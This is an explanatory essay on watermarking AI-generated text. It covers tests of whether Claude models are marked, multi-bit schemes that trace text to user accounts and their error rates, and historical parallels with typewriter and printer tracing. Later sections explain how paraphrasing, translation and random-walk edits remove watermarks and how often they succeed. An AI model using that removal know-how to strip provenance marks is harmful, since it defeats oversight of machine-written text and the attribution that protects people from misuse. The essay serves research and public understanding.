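In a new version of the test, Claude had to put together a forty-digit number that did not appear in that form in the prompt. The frequency of Fable's most common choice of fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit. It varied by 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. The result was still inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others.

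By November Anthropic listed both of the other models as marked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 points to 47, in nearly the same pattern as Fable's and without any refusals, while Haiku 4.5's had hardly changed. Large variation alone proves little, since an open-weight model with no watermark varied by 59 points in a similar test. The change in Sonnet 5 is much better evidence, because the prompts were identical and Anthropic had begun marking the model between the two tests. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's variation as well, but cannot explain why Haiku 4.5 showed no similar effect. Desyatirikov has asked for access to Anthropic's detector, which could establish whether the responses were marked.

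## Tracing AI text to an account

An ordinary watermark identifies only the provider, which is much less than the Soviet authorities wanted from their register. To trace text to an account, a provider must vary the mark by account. It can give every account its own key, or use one key for everybody and hide an account number in the choice of words. Researchers call the second technique multi-bit watermarking and the hidden number its payload. Anthropic does neither with Claude. Academic researchers developed the multi-bit methods described here and tested them on open-weight models.

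### A separate key for each account

When each account has its own key, the provider watermarks each response with the key of the account that requested it. To trace a text, the detector tries the keys one by one until one matches. The list of keys is a complete register because the provider creates each entry when it opens the account.

The trouble is the number of keys. In the earlier green-list example, 140 green tokens out of 200 gave a z-score that chance alone would produce about 8 times in a billion. For a single key this is very strong evidence. But suppose that the provider has 100 million accounts, and that the text in question is by a person who never used the model. The number of accounts expected to match by chance is

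100,000,000 × 8/1,000,000,000 = 0.8

If the keys behave independently, the probability that the search matches at least one innocent customer is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%.

To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, the provider needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10 billion for each key. In the green-list example, this would raise the detector's threshold only from 140 green tokens to 145, still below the average of 159.5 in the marked passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested.

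The calculation assumes that all keys are equally good, but Dao and colleagues showed that some fit ordinary human prose too well. A provider that draws 100 million keys can expect to draw some of these. If everyone shares one bad key, false positives rise for all texts and the provider may notice, but with separate keys the errors fall repeatedly on the same few account holders. Phan and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate for the number of keys or users a system will actually have, since the rate for one key can be badly misleading.

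Searching fewer accounts avoids most of the problem, as a smaller search did with typewriters. If investigators already suspect five accounts, the detector needs to try only five keys, and even at the original threshold the expected number of false matches is 4 in 100 million.

Searching every account is also slow. Checking a 200-token text against 100 million keys takes 20 billion operations. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes timings for an older method, CycleShift, which uses a different version of its secret pattern for every possible message. CycleShift took 3 seconds to read a 12-bit message and 15 seconds to read an 18-bit one. Guo and colleagues did not run it on longer messages.

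### Hiding a number in the text

A payload lets the detector read the account number directly. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ accounts. Twenty-six bits are enough for about 67 million accounts and 27 bits for about 134 million, so a provider with 100 million accounts needs 27.

In many multi-bit methods, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each new token to one bit of the payload. It makes one set of tokens more likely if that bit is 0 and another if it is 1. The detector works out which bit each token belongs to, then counts the tokens from each set to decide whether the bit is 0 or 1.

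This spreads the evidence thinly. A text of 200 tokens has only about seven tokens for each of 27 bits, and because the assignment is random, some bits get fewer. According to Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMark*, every bit of an L-bit payload will get at least one token, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of tokens n satisfies

n ≥ L × ln(L/δ)

For 32 bits and a probability of 99%, this comes to about 260 tokens. A single token is very weak evidence for a bit, so reading the bits reliably takes more than that.

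### How PURA embeds a number

PURA, published in August 2026, hides the payload without changing the model's average probabilities. The software assigns every possible next token a stretch of a line from 0 to 1, as long as the token's probability. In the weather sentence, "grey" might occupy the line from 0 to 0.45, "overcast" from 0.45 to 0.80, and all other words the rest. The software then picks a point on the line and outputs the token there. The key determines the order of the tokens, which makes it hard for an outsider to work out where each one lies.

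For each token, the software goes through these steps:

1. It uses the key and the two preceding tokens to compute a starting point, U.
2. It decides how many payload bits the next token should carry, from none to three. The more uncertain the model is about the next token, the more bits it can carry. If the same two preceding tokens have already occurred in the response, the software leaves the next token unmarked.
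3. It uses the key and the preceding tokens again to choose where in the payload to read those bits.
4. It moves the point along the line by a distance that depends on the bits, continuing from 0 if it passes 1.
5. It outputs the token at the new point.

The new point A is

A = U + (S + 0.5)/K (mod 1)

where K is the number of values the bits could have, S is a whole number from 0 to K − 1 that stands for their actual value, and "mod 1" means starting again from 0 after reaching 1.

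With one bit, K is 2, so a 0 moves the point by 0.25 and a 1 moves it by 0.75. Suppose U is 0.90. If the bit is 0, the point moves to 0.15 and the model writes "grey". If the bit is 1, it moves to 0.65 and the model writes "overcast". U is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, so the new point is too, and "grey" still comes up 45% of the time whatever the payload.

When a token carries two or three bits, Guo and colleagues number the positions with a Gray code, an ordering in which neighbours differ by only one bit. For two bits, the order is 00, 01, 11, 10. With this numbering, a small error in locating the point usually corrupts only one bit. In ordinary binary counting, the same error could corrupt three, because the step from 011 to 100 changes every bit.

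### How PURA reads and repairs the number

To read the payload, the detector needs the key and a model that can estimate the token probabilities, either the original model or a smaller related one. Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to generate the text and the 3-billion-parameter version to estimate the probabilities.

The detector rebuilds the line for each token and compares the token's stretch with the points that each bit value would have produced. Here, those points are 0.15 for a 0 and 0.65 for a 1. "Overcast" covers the second point and is far from the first, so it is good evidence for a 1. If "grey" had a probability of 80% and covered the line from 0 to 0.80, it would include both points and provide no evidence either way.

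The detector expresses each token's evidence as

Λ = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability, judging from that token alone, that the bit is a 1. Positive values support a 1, negative values support a 0, and values near zero count for little. The detector adds up all the values for each bit and takes the sign of the total. Editing can scramble some of the evidence, but scrambled values tend to cancel out, while those from intact passages point the same way.

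The last step is error correction. For a 36-bit payload, PURA divides the bits into four blocks of nine and adds a parity bit to each, chosen so that the number of 1s in the block is even. If the detector finds an odd number, at least one bit must be wrong, and it flips the least certain bit, the one whose total was closest to zero. This method adds only four bits, but it can fail. Two errors in the same block leave the parity even, so the detector misses them. If the flipped bit was actually right, the flip adds another error.

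With 36 bits embedded in 200 tokens, the smaller model recovered 99.02% of the bits, and it recovered all 36 in 91.7% of texts. The original model, which a provider would have, recovered all 36 in 97.2% of texts.

### One wrong bit

An account number with one wrong bit is a different account number, so the share of correct bits can greatly overstate how well a method would trace accounts. In the same 36-bit test, a rival method called BiMark recovered 94% of the bits but only 29% of the complete payloads.

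HiMark and WorldCup both adapt SynthID-Text's knockout tournament. HiMark draws 2,048 candidate tokens. In each pairing it prefers the one whose score equals the bit being embedded, and it draws the final token from the survivors that match the bit most often. Its detector needs the key but not the model. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses two opposite sets of scores, so a token that does well for a 0 does badly for a 1, and embeds two bits in each token.

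Zhu and colleagues report an "extraction accuracy" of 90.01% for 32 bits in 300 tokens after a program had lightly paraphrased the text. This is almost certainly the share of individual bits read correctly, because the accuracy was still 50.63% when they used the wrong key. Random guessing would get about half the bits right, but it would get even an eight-bit message entirely right only once in 256 tries.

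If errors in different bits are independent, the probability that all 32 are right is

0.9001³² ≈ 0.034

or about 3%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Method | Bits | Tokens | Bits right | All bits right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURA | 36 | 200 | 99.02% | 70% |
| HiMark | 32 | 300 | 97.32% | 42% |
| WorldCup on Llama-3-8B | 32 | up to 256 | 95.8% | 25% |
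| WorldCup on Gemma-2-9B | 32 | up to 256 | 90.5% | 4% |
| HiMark, paraphrased text | 32 | 300 | 90.01% | 3% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because errors tend to cluster in the same texts. PURA recovered the complete payload in 91.7% of texts, compared with the column's estimate of 70%. Guo and colleagues also tested 18-bit payloads in paraphrased text with parity repair switched off. The detector got 90.79% of the bits right. If errors were independent, it would have recovered about 18% of payloads completely, but it recovered 37.8%. HiMark may therefore do better than 3%, although Zhu and colleagues give no figure for complete payloads and describe no error correction. Even at several times that rate, most paraphrased texts would still produce a wrong number.

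PURA's lead is also less secure than the table suggests. *ClockMark* (Qiu, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested PURA with 32 bits in 200 tokens. On news-like text, PURA got 98.00% of bits correct, close to the 98.90% for the paper's own method. On long answers to questions, PURA trailed by more than eight percentage points, which puts it below 92%. Qiu and colleagues designed the competing method, so they had a reason to want a gap. But chatbots answer questions, so the result is a reason not to rely on tests in which a model simply continues a web page.

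The share of bits recovered also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues tested WorldCup on three models trained to follow instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, it recovered only 66% to 80% of the bits, depending on the task (translation, summarisation, question answering or maths problems). Even at 80%, a 27-bit account number would survive intact in only about one text in 400, if errors were independent.

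An incomplete number can still narrow the search. If the detector can read 20 of the 27 bits with confidence, about 95 of the 100 million accounts will match. Guo and colleagues suggest using partial evidence this way when a text is too short or too heavily rewritten for the detector to recover the full number. The resulting list of accounts resembles the KGB's list of typewriters with 6-LIT type, except that the 95 account holders may have nothing in common apart from those 20 bits.

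### Numbers that belong to the wrong account

A multi-bit detector can produce an account number even from text that has no watermark. Qiu and colleagues note this about their own decoder, and PURA's decoder also assigns every bit a value whether or not the text is watermarked. With 27-bit account numbers and 100 million accounts, about three-quarters of the possible numbers are in use, so a novel from 1950 would have about that chance of being traced to a real customer.

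The provider should first test whether the text has a watermark. Qiu and colleagues do this by measuring how strong the votes are, regardless of their direction. Their test detected the watermark in 99.8% of 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without more bits, however, about three-quarters of the false positives would still lead to an innocent account.

A longer payload makes such accidents easier to catch. If the provider scatters 100 million account numbers at random over the 69 billion values of a 36-bit payload, only about one value in 687 is in use. Most wrong readings will then match no account, so the provider will know there was an error.

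This benefit can outweigh the lower accuracy of a long payload. With the smaller model as reader, PURA failed to recover 4.2% of 30-bit payloads and 8.3% of 36-bit ones. About 9% of 30-bit values would belong to an account, so roughly one marked text in 260 would lead to the wrong customer. With 36-bit payloads, it would be about one in 8,300.

### Yellow dots

Colour laser printers are a closer precedent for account numbers than typewriters, because their manufacturers added a mark on purpose. Many models print a pattern of tiny yellow dots over the whole page, mainly to help governments trace counterfeit money. The dots are nearly invisible on white paper but show up under blue light and a magnifying glass.

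In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, worked out the code in the dots printed by Xerox's DocuColor printers. The dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats across the page. They encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, to the minute. One row and one column hold parity bits, so a reader can find a missing dot much as PURA finds a wrong bit.

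The serial number identifies the printer, but investigators need sales records to find the buyer. The manufacturer may know which dealer or company received the machine, and a warranty registration or service contract may give a name and address. If someone bought the printer second-hand for cash, investigators may be able to trace it only to the first owner. They could also get no further than a shop, as would have happened with Shipilov's typewriter. An AI provider has a better starting point, because a customer needs an account before the account's number can go into any text.

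The time encoded in the dots helps when several people share a printer. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a leaked National Security Agency report, and outsiders decoded the dots in the scan, which gave a printing date of 9 May. A serial number and a date do not identify a person, so the FBI's affidavit relied instead on the agency's computer records. These showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the news site.

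A watermark could also carry the time, but this would take up more of the payload. A year has 525,600 minutes, which require 20 bits, so the account number and the minute together need 47 bits. WorldCup recovered 91.6% of the bits when it embedded 48 bits in up to 256 tokens on Llama-3-8B. If the errors were independent, less than 2% of texts would yield the complete payload without error. A short chatbot answer has no room to repeat the payload the way a printer can repeat its grid many times on one page.

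### Who was using the account?

A provider can trace text to the right account and still identify the wrong person. The KGB had the same problem with typewriters, since it also had to find out who had used the machine. A family may share a subscription, or colleagues may share a password. Thieves steal and sell login details, and some customers sign up under false names or resell access to people unknown to the provider.

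These errors can easily outnumber those of the watermark. Suppose the detector finds the wrong account once in 10,000 traces, but someone other than the registered holder is using one account in 20. About 5% of traces will then lead to the wrong person, nearly always because someone else was using the account, and a more accurate watermark would barely reduce that share.

Identity checks can help detect false names. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was introducing checks of government ID and selfies for "a few use cases", and that ChatGPT and Gemini did not require them. But passing a check once does not show who typed a particular prompt months later, and a thief who takes over a verified account appears to be its owner.

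Tracing text from a business account takes another step. If a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on a provider's model, every reply may come from the shop's single account. The account number would identify the shop, and only the shop's records could show which customer received the reply. The shop may have deleted those records or never asked visitors to sign in. The provider could put a separate number for each customer into the payload, but only if the shop sent the customer's identity with every request, which many businesses would be reluctant to do.

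Copying also means that a trace may lead to someone other than the person who used the text. If a student posts a chatbot's answer online and a stranger uses it in a threatening letter, the payload leads to the student's account. That may help investigators find where the wording began, but the student had nothing to do with the threat.

Guo and colleagues warn against automatic or punitive decisions based on a watermark alone, and recommend that payloads contain no personal information by default. A provider could keep personal information out of the payload by using a random number and storing the list that links it to a customer separately. Someone who could read the payloads but not the list could still connect everything the customer published from that account, much as the typewriter match in Sverdlovsk connected two sets of leaflets. Phan and colleagues count such lasting links among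 the privacy risks of user-level marks, and want providers to decide in advance who may look up the identity behind a number, how long to keep the list and how to cancel a compromised number.

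## What happens to a watermark when the text is changed

Most of the detection rates given so far are for text exactly as a model wrote it. But people shorten a model's drafts, change their tone, translate them or paste a paragraph into their own writing. Phan and colleagues therefore treat results on unedited text as an upper limit on how well a detector can work in practice.

### Retyping and rewording

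The changes that remove a typewriter's trace often leave a watermark alone, and the reverse is also true.

| What someone does | Trace of the first typewriter | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Retypes the text word for word on another machine | Lost | Intact |
| Rewords it and types the result on the same machine | Intact | Weakened or lost |
| Photographs or photocopies the page | Large faults survive, fine damage may blur | Intact |
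| Quotes two sentences in a text typed elsewhere | Lost | Usually too short to detect |
| Translates it and types it on another machine | Lost | Mostly lost |

Rewording a text can also add a new trace, as retyping did with samizdat. If someone asks Gemini to rephrase an answer from Claude, the result will probably carry Google's mark and little of Anthropic's. Google's detector would correctly attribute the wording to Gemini, but anyone who concluded that the text originated there would be wrong. Rewording by hand, or with a model that has no watermark, adds no new mark.

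Removing a typewriter's trace also took more effort than rewording watermarked text does. A Soviet typist needed a second typewriter and time to retype everything, while software can reword a page in seconds.

### How much signal an edit destroys

In the earlier green-list example, a text of 200 tokens had 140 green ones, for a z-score of 5.7. The detector tests each token against a list that depends on the token before it, so a test keeps its signal only if both tokens survive. Suppose an editor who knows nothing of the key replaces 30% of the tokens at random. The probability that two neighbours both survive is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so about 98 of the 200 tests are unaffected, and 70% of those still come out green. The other 102 are now a matter of chance, and half of them will be green:

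98 × 0.7 + 102 × 0.5 ≈ 120

The surplus has fallen from 40 tokens to about 20, and z from 5.7 to about 2.8. Chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the new one in roughly 1 text in 400, and one at least as high as the original in 8 texts in a billion. A detector with a threshold of z = 4 would probably miss the text, although 70% of its tokens are still the model's.

In general, the share of tests that survive is

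(1 − r)^(h + 1)

where r is the share of tokens replaced and h is the number of preceding tokens that each test depends on. The green list in the example uses one, while Google's experiments with SynthID-Text used four. The table gives the expected z-score for the same 200 tokens under both arrangements.

| Tokens replaced | Tests left, h = 1 | z | Tests left, h = 4 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 4.6 | 59% | 3.3 |
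| 20% | 64% | 3.6 | 33% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 49% | 2.8 | 17% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.4 | 3% | 0.2 |

Designers accept the greater fragility of a long context because it makes the pattern harder for outsiders to work out.

Scattered replacements do the most damage. If the editor instead rewrites a single run of 60 tokens, only 61 tests lose their signal when h = 1, and z stays at about 3.9. Similarly, a samizdat typist who accidentally skips a line removes the evidence in the missing words, but the rest of the text loses only the test at the join.

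Mixing watermarked text with other writing lowers the score even if all the marked words are intact. If a student pastes the original 200 tokens into an essay with 600 tokens of their own, the surplus is still 40, but the standard deviation doubles and z falls to 2.8. A detector can look for the stretch of text with the highest score, which would bring z back to about 5.7. But it has to test many stretches, and as with a search through a register of typewriters, each test is another chance for a false match, so the threshold has to be higher.

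### Light edits, paraphrase and translation

According to OpenAI figures that Rijo reported, changing a quarter of the words in 200-token passages lowers the watermark's detection rate from about 80% to 17%, with a 1% false-positive target. A careful writer might change that many words without thinking about the watermark.

Better designs can offset some of the damage that editing does to a watermark. *TTMark* (2026) describes an addition to existing watermarks that puts another signal into pairs of tokens, and a detector that searches for the best local alignment after an edit. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the addition raised detection of SynthID-Text by 13.3 percentage points when a language model reworded 30% of each passage, and by 12.3 points when the model translated the same share into another language and back.

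Rewriting the whole text does more damage. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, compared eleven watermarks, including their own, called DEW. A small Llama model wrote passages of 200 tokens, and GPT-4o mini then paraphrased or translated them while keeping the meaning and tone. These are the detection rates for five of the watermarks at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%:

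| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | In German | In French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| ATW | 100% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| SIR | 97.4% | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% |
| DEW, stronger setting | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

The last three take account of the text's meaning. About 1% of unmarked texts would also test positive, but Schäfer and colleagues set the thresholds for that rate on unaltered English, and the detectors might flag unmarked German or French more or less often. Even so, translation left almost nothing of the green list or SynthID-Text.

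Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMark*, ran similar tests with larger models, also at a 1% false-positive rate. For one of the models, tested on a collection of book summaries, detection of the green list fell from 100% to 64% after an ordinary rewrite and to 34% after a rewrite that avoided the original wording. For SynthID-Text, the corresponding figures were 99.8%, 24% and 10%.

The two sets of tests ranked the older methods differently. SynthID-Text survived paraphrasing about twice as often as the green list in one and less than half as often in the other. The models, texts and settings all differed, and a designer can strengthen the green list by accepting somewhat worse prose, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere. But in both tests, after an ordinary paraphrase, the detector missed more than half of the passages marked with SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks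 in Gemini and Claude.

Translating text into another language and back into English damaged the watermark less than translating it one way. Huo and colleagues still detected SynthID-Text in 13% to 53% of the texts translated back into English, depending on the model and the material, probably because translating back restores many of the original words.

The green list's designers tested both mixing and rewriting by hand in earlier work. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) inserted 150 marked tokens into human writing to make a 600-token document. They measured how often a document with marked text scored higher than one without, where guessing would give 50%. The figure is above 95% in their introduction but below 85% in their results section, for a document of this length with the same share of marked text. The difference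 may come from the version of the watermark or the detector. Either figure would be poor for a test that has to keep false accusations rare.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the watermark, and offered $100 gift certificates for the best attempts. The students did better than the paraphrasing software of the time, but the detector still found the watermark after an average of about 800 tokens, or some 600 words, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Current language models are much better at rewriting than those of 2023, so they may now be a harder test than the students were.

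### Watermarks tied to meaning

A meaning-based watermark is designed so that a small change in meaning makes only a small change in the signal.

DEW does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or passages so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The software computes one embedding for the last few tokens and another for each candidate for the next token, and scrambles them all with the secret key. It then measures how closely each candidate's numbers line up with those of the preceding text and adjusts the candidate's score by

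λ × tanh(c × s)

where s is the alignment, from −1 to 1, λ is the strength of the watermark and c is a constant. The tanh function keeps any adjustment from exceeding λ. If an editor later replaces "grey" with "gloomy", the new word has a similar embedding and keeps part of the signal. The encoder for the preceding text also works across languages, which helps to explain the results in German and French.

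DEW's added strength lowered the quality of its text, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The model chose unmarked text over DEW's output more often than the reverse, by 11 percentage points, but chose about equally between unmarked text and SynthID-Text's output. A weaker setting of DEW narrowed the gap to about 5 points but also reduced detection after paraphrasing from 54% to 35%.

Huo and colleagues designed SAMark, a watermark that works on whole sentences. The software drafts 64 candidates for the next sentence and picks one whose meaning falls in a favoured region, defined by the key and a random choice for each response. The detector scores each sentence by its own meaning alone, so an editor can reorder the sentences without affecting detection. After the rewrite that avoided the original wording, the detector still found 88% of the marked book summaries, compared with 10% for SynthID-Text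 on the same model. But the model had to generate about 47 tokens for every token it kept, which would be very expensive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

SAMark may also produce false positives, because its detector has to infer from the text which region the software favoured. A person's essay usually stays on one subject, so its sentences may cluster in one region without any watermark. Huo and colleagues set their thresholds from sample texts to allow for this, but Dao and colleagues found with SynthID-Text that such a threshold can fail on other kinds of writing.

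A watermark that uses meaning is not necessarily robust. ATW was the best of the eleven against paraphrasing but was nearly useless after translation. Earlier sentence-based watermarks did badly in Huo and colleagues' tests even when software only swapped words for synonyms. The best results for DEW and SAMark also come from their own designers. The watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT depend on the exact tokens.

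### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no design can solve the problem completely. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only certain specified changes, and at the very least it survives copying and pasting. Their theorem is that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

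1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

In the proof, an attacker makes one small change after another and keeps only those that do not lower the quality. After enough changes, the text is in effect a random pick from all the good answers and no longer depends on the marked one, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards does not depend on its starting order. Because the attacker never used the key, the final text is as unrelated to it as something a person wrote, so the detector will flag it only at the false-positive rate, ε. If the second assumption holds for nearly all the answers the model might give, the attacker succeeds with a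 probability close to 1 − ε. Lowering the false-positive rate to protect human writers therefore also makes the attack more likely to succeed.

The attack needs both assumptions. Without the first, the attacker cannot tell a good change from a bad one, and the text deteriorates. If the second fails, the text may never get far enough from the original. Some prompts, such as a set of equations to solve in a fixed format, have only one correct answer, and small changes would only spoil it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model could not watermark such an answer either.

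The theorem guarantees the attacker a text of equal quality, but not necessarily one with the same meaning. That is enough for a student who only needs an essay that would get the same grade. It would not have helped a samizdat reader who wanted a particular poem by Brodsky, and it does not help someone today who needs to pass on the contents of an AI-written memo. To keep the meaning, they would have to paraphrase, and the theorem does not guarantee that a faithful paraphrase will remove the watermark.

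Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on 200-token news passages. The average z-score for the green list fell from 6.2 to 1.6, well below any sensible detection threshold. GPT-4 rated the altered texts slightly worse than the originals, by 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. That rating covers only the texts from which the attack removed the mark.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, using three watermarks: the green list, SIR and ATW. To test the first assumption, they compared automated judges' verdicts on altered texts with people's ratings. The best judge scored 77% on a measure that combines missed and false approvals, and its mistakes would accumulate over a long series of changes.

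To test the second assumption, the researchers checked whether a text ever loses its connection to the original. Language models had to decide which of two starting texts an altered text came from, after it had undergone up to 1,000 small changes. In each of 4,555 tests, at least one of the three models chose correctly. The altered texts were still far from the random pick that the proof requires.

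Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest one reason. Suppose *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story. Changing one into the other in small steps would probably produce a muddle of both along the way, which a strict judge would reject.

The attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average, but from only about 10% without making the text worse, as judged by human reviewers. These averages include seven ways of altering the text, some of which hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose one that works well. The most successful method for each watermark removed it without loss of quality in about 18% of cases for ATW, 23% for the green list and 49% for SIR. These figures are rough because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method.

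The test of origins is also limited evidence about watermarks, because a story can keep its plot long after it has lost the words that carried the mark. The experiments therefore undermine the theorem's second assumption but do not show that watermarks are safe in practice. The results are also unlikely to last, because the judges were models from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues expected the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attacks work.

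*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects to the first assumption for computer code. The attacker would have to check that an altered program still does exactly what the prompt asked, and no general procedure can do that for every program. This is a sound objection to applying the theorem to all code, although a programmer with a good set of tests may be able to judge well enough. The objection also does little to help providers, since Nemecek and colleagues could barely detect SynthID-Text even in unaltered code.

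### Long texts

Kirchenbauer and colleagues make a different argument for watermarks, based on length. People who reword a text usually keep some of its phrases, and even a small surplus of green tokens becomes detectable if the text is long enough. The number of tokens needed to reach a given z-score is

T = z² (1 − g) / (ε² g)

where g is the green share expected by chance and ε, in this formula, is the relative surplus. Suppose that g is 50% and rewording leaves 60% of the tokens green. Then ε is 0.2, and the expected score reaches z = 4 after 400 tokens. If only 52% are green, it takes 10,000. The graduate students worked on text with g = 25%, and by this formula their rewritten passages were still about 31% green. Guo and colleagues prove a comparable result for account numbers, with errors in each bit falling exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the editing stays within certain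 limits.

The argument fails if the rewriting leaves no surplus of green tokens, as a translation may. False positives are also a problem. If the provider has drawn one of the bad keys that Dao and colleagues describe, and that key makes 52% of a novelist's tokens green, a 10,000-token chapter will also reach z = 4, and the detector won't be able to distinguish it from a thoroughly reworded AI text. A provider that tries to detect weaker signals therefore needs to know more about how its key behaves on human writing.

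### If only careless users are caught

Many people have no reason to remove a watermark or do not know it is there. A detector that catches only these people can still be useful, but that depends largely on how much harm its mistakes cause.

In a hypothetical example, a university receives 1,000 essays, 800 written by students and 200 by ChatGPT. Half of the ChatGPT essays are unedited, and students changed a quarter of the words in the other half. If detection rates were the same as for OpenAI's 200-token passages, the detector would flag 80 of the unedited ChatGPT essays, 17 of the edited ones and 8 that students wrote themselves. Longer essays would be easier to detect, but the pattern would be similar. Of the flagged essays, 92% would be AI-written, but eight honest students would still be under suspicion. A negative result would mean very little, because the detector would miss 103 of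 the 200 AI-written essays.

The burden would also fall unevenly. Students who edited their essays made up half of those who used ChatGPT, but fewer than a fifth of those caught. A student who only had a chatbot translate their own essay could be flagged, while one who reworded a chatbot's essay would probably not be. Kirchenbauer and colleagues are also doubtful about classroom use, because a false accusation is serious while a correct detection does little for anyone's education. They see more promise in filtering spam and fake news on social media, where a watermark could be one clue among several.

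A better use of watermarks is keeping AI-written text out of the data used to train new models. Zhang and colleagues accept that even weak watermarks can help with this. Most people who post a chatbot's answer online are not trying to deceive a training company. If the company discards some human writing by mistake, it loses a little data but does not accuse anyone.

Weak evidence can also add up over many texts, as Phan and colleagues point out. Suppose a website publishes 400 articles after its staff have edited them so heavily that the average z-score is only 0.5. No single article would be suspicious, but if the articles are independent, the combined score is 0.5 × √400 = 10. That would be strong evidence that the site relies on the model, as long as comparable human articles average zero with the same key. It would not show which articles the model had written.

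The KGB's results are a reasonable guide to whom a watermark would help police catch. The KGB was best at tracing letters and worst at tracing pamphlets, and many of the people it identified were pupils or pensioners. A watermark might likewise help police trace someone who angrily pastes a threat straight from a chatbot, but help much less with a group that plans its leaflets and rewrites them before distributing them.

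## Forged attribution: typewriters and watermarks compared

If an examiner or a detector misses a match, investigators still have their other evidence and can keep looking. A false match gives them a suspect, so they may end the search. The person they accuse then has to argue against evidence that appears scientific.

A stricter test makes chance matches rarer, but it does little against forged attribution, in which someone makes a text appear to come from a source that did not produce it. Suppose investigators think it 50% likely that a suspect's typewriter produced a page, and allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone forged the page to incriminate the suspect. An unrelated machine would match 1 time in 125,000. If the page matches, forgery is a far likelier innocent explanation than coincidence:

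0.001 / (0.499 × 1/125,000) ≈ 250

Even if a test produced chance matches only once in 10 billion, the probability of forgery would still be about 0.2%, because a good forgery passes the test as easily as a genuine page.

### The case against Alger Hiss

The best-known dispute over a forged typewriter arose from the American perjury case against Alger Hiss. In August 1948 Whittaker Chambers, a magazine editor who had once spied for the Soviet Union, publicly named Hiss, a former State Department official, as a Communist. Hiss sued him for libel. In November Chambers produced four handwritten notes and 65 typed pages, which copied or summarised government papers from early 1938, and said that Hiss had supplied them. Hiss denied it under oath, and a grand jury charged him with perjury. His first trial ended without a verdict, but the jury at his second trial convicted him in January 1950.

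An FBI examiner named Feehan compared the typed pages, known as the Baltimore documents, with four documents that Hiss's wife Priscilla had typed on the family's Woodstock typewriter. He concluded that the same machine had typed both sets, except for one Baltimore document. Like the comparison of leaflets in Sverdlovsk, this comparison required only the pages, not the typewriter.

Hiss's lawyers accepted the match, since their own experts agreed with it. They argued that the family had given the typewriter to a former maid before 1938, and that an associate of Chambers had found it there and secretly used it. A typeface comparison could not refute this, because a page typed on the real machine matches no matter who typed it. The prosecutor tried to show that Priscilla Hiss was the typist by pointing to errors that occurred in both sets, such as "f" for "g". But the FBI laboratory had concluded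 that no expert could identify her from those errors, as Judge Owen recounted when he rejected Hiss's last petition in *In Re Hiss* (1982).

### Tytell's copy of the typewriter

At his sentencing, Hiss offered a different explanation, which he called "forgery by typewriter". On this theory, someone had built a second Woodstock that typed like his. His new lawyer, Chester Lane, hired Martin Tytell, a New York typewriter dealer, to find out whether anyone could do that. *The $7,500 Typewriter I Built For Alger Hiss* (Tytell and Kursh, 1952) describes the work. Tytell had to copy the machine from typed samples alone, without seeing it.

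He began with another old Woodstock and collected nearly 2,000 pieces of type, looking for ones unworn enough that he could engrave the original's defects into them. He adjusted the position of the letters. The spacing between lines also had to match, so he had a company grind a rubber roller to the right size and hardness. Finally, he reproduced a fault that crowded letters together towards the right-hand edge of the page. The job lasted, with long interruptions, from the spring of 1950 to January 1952.

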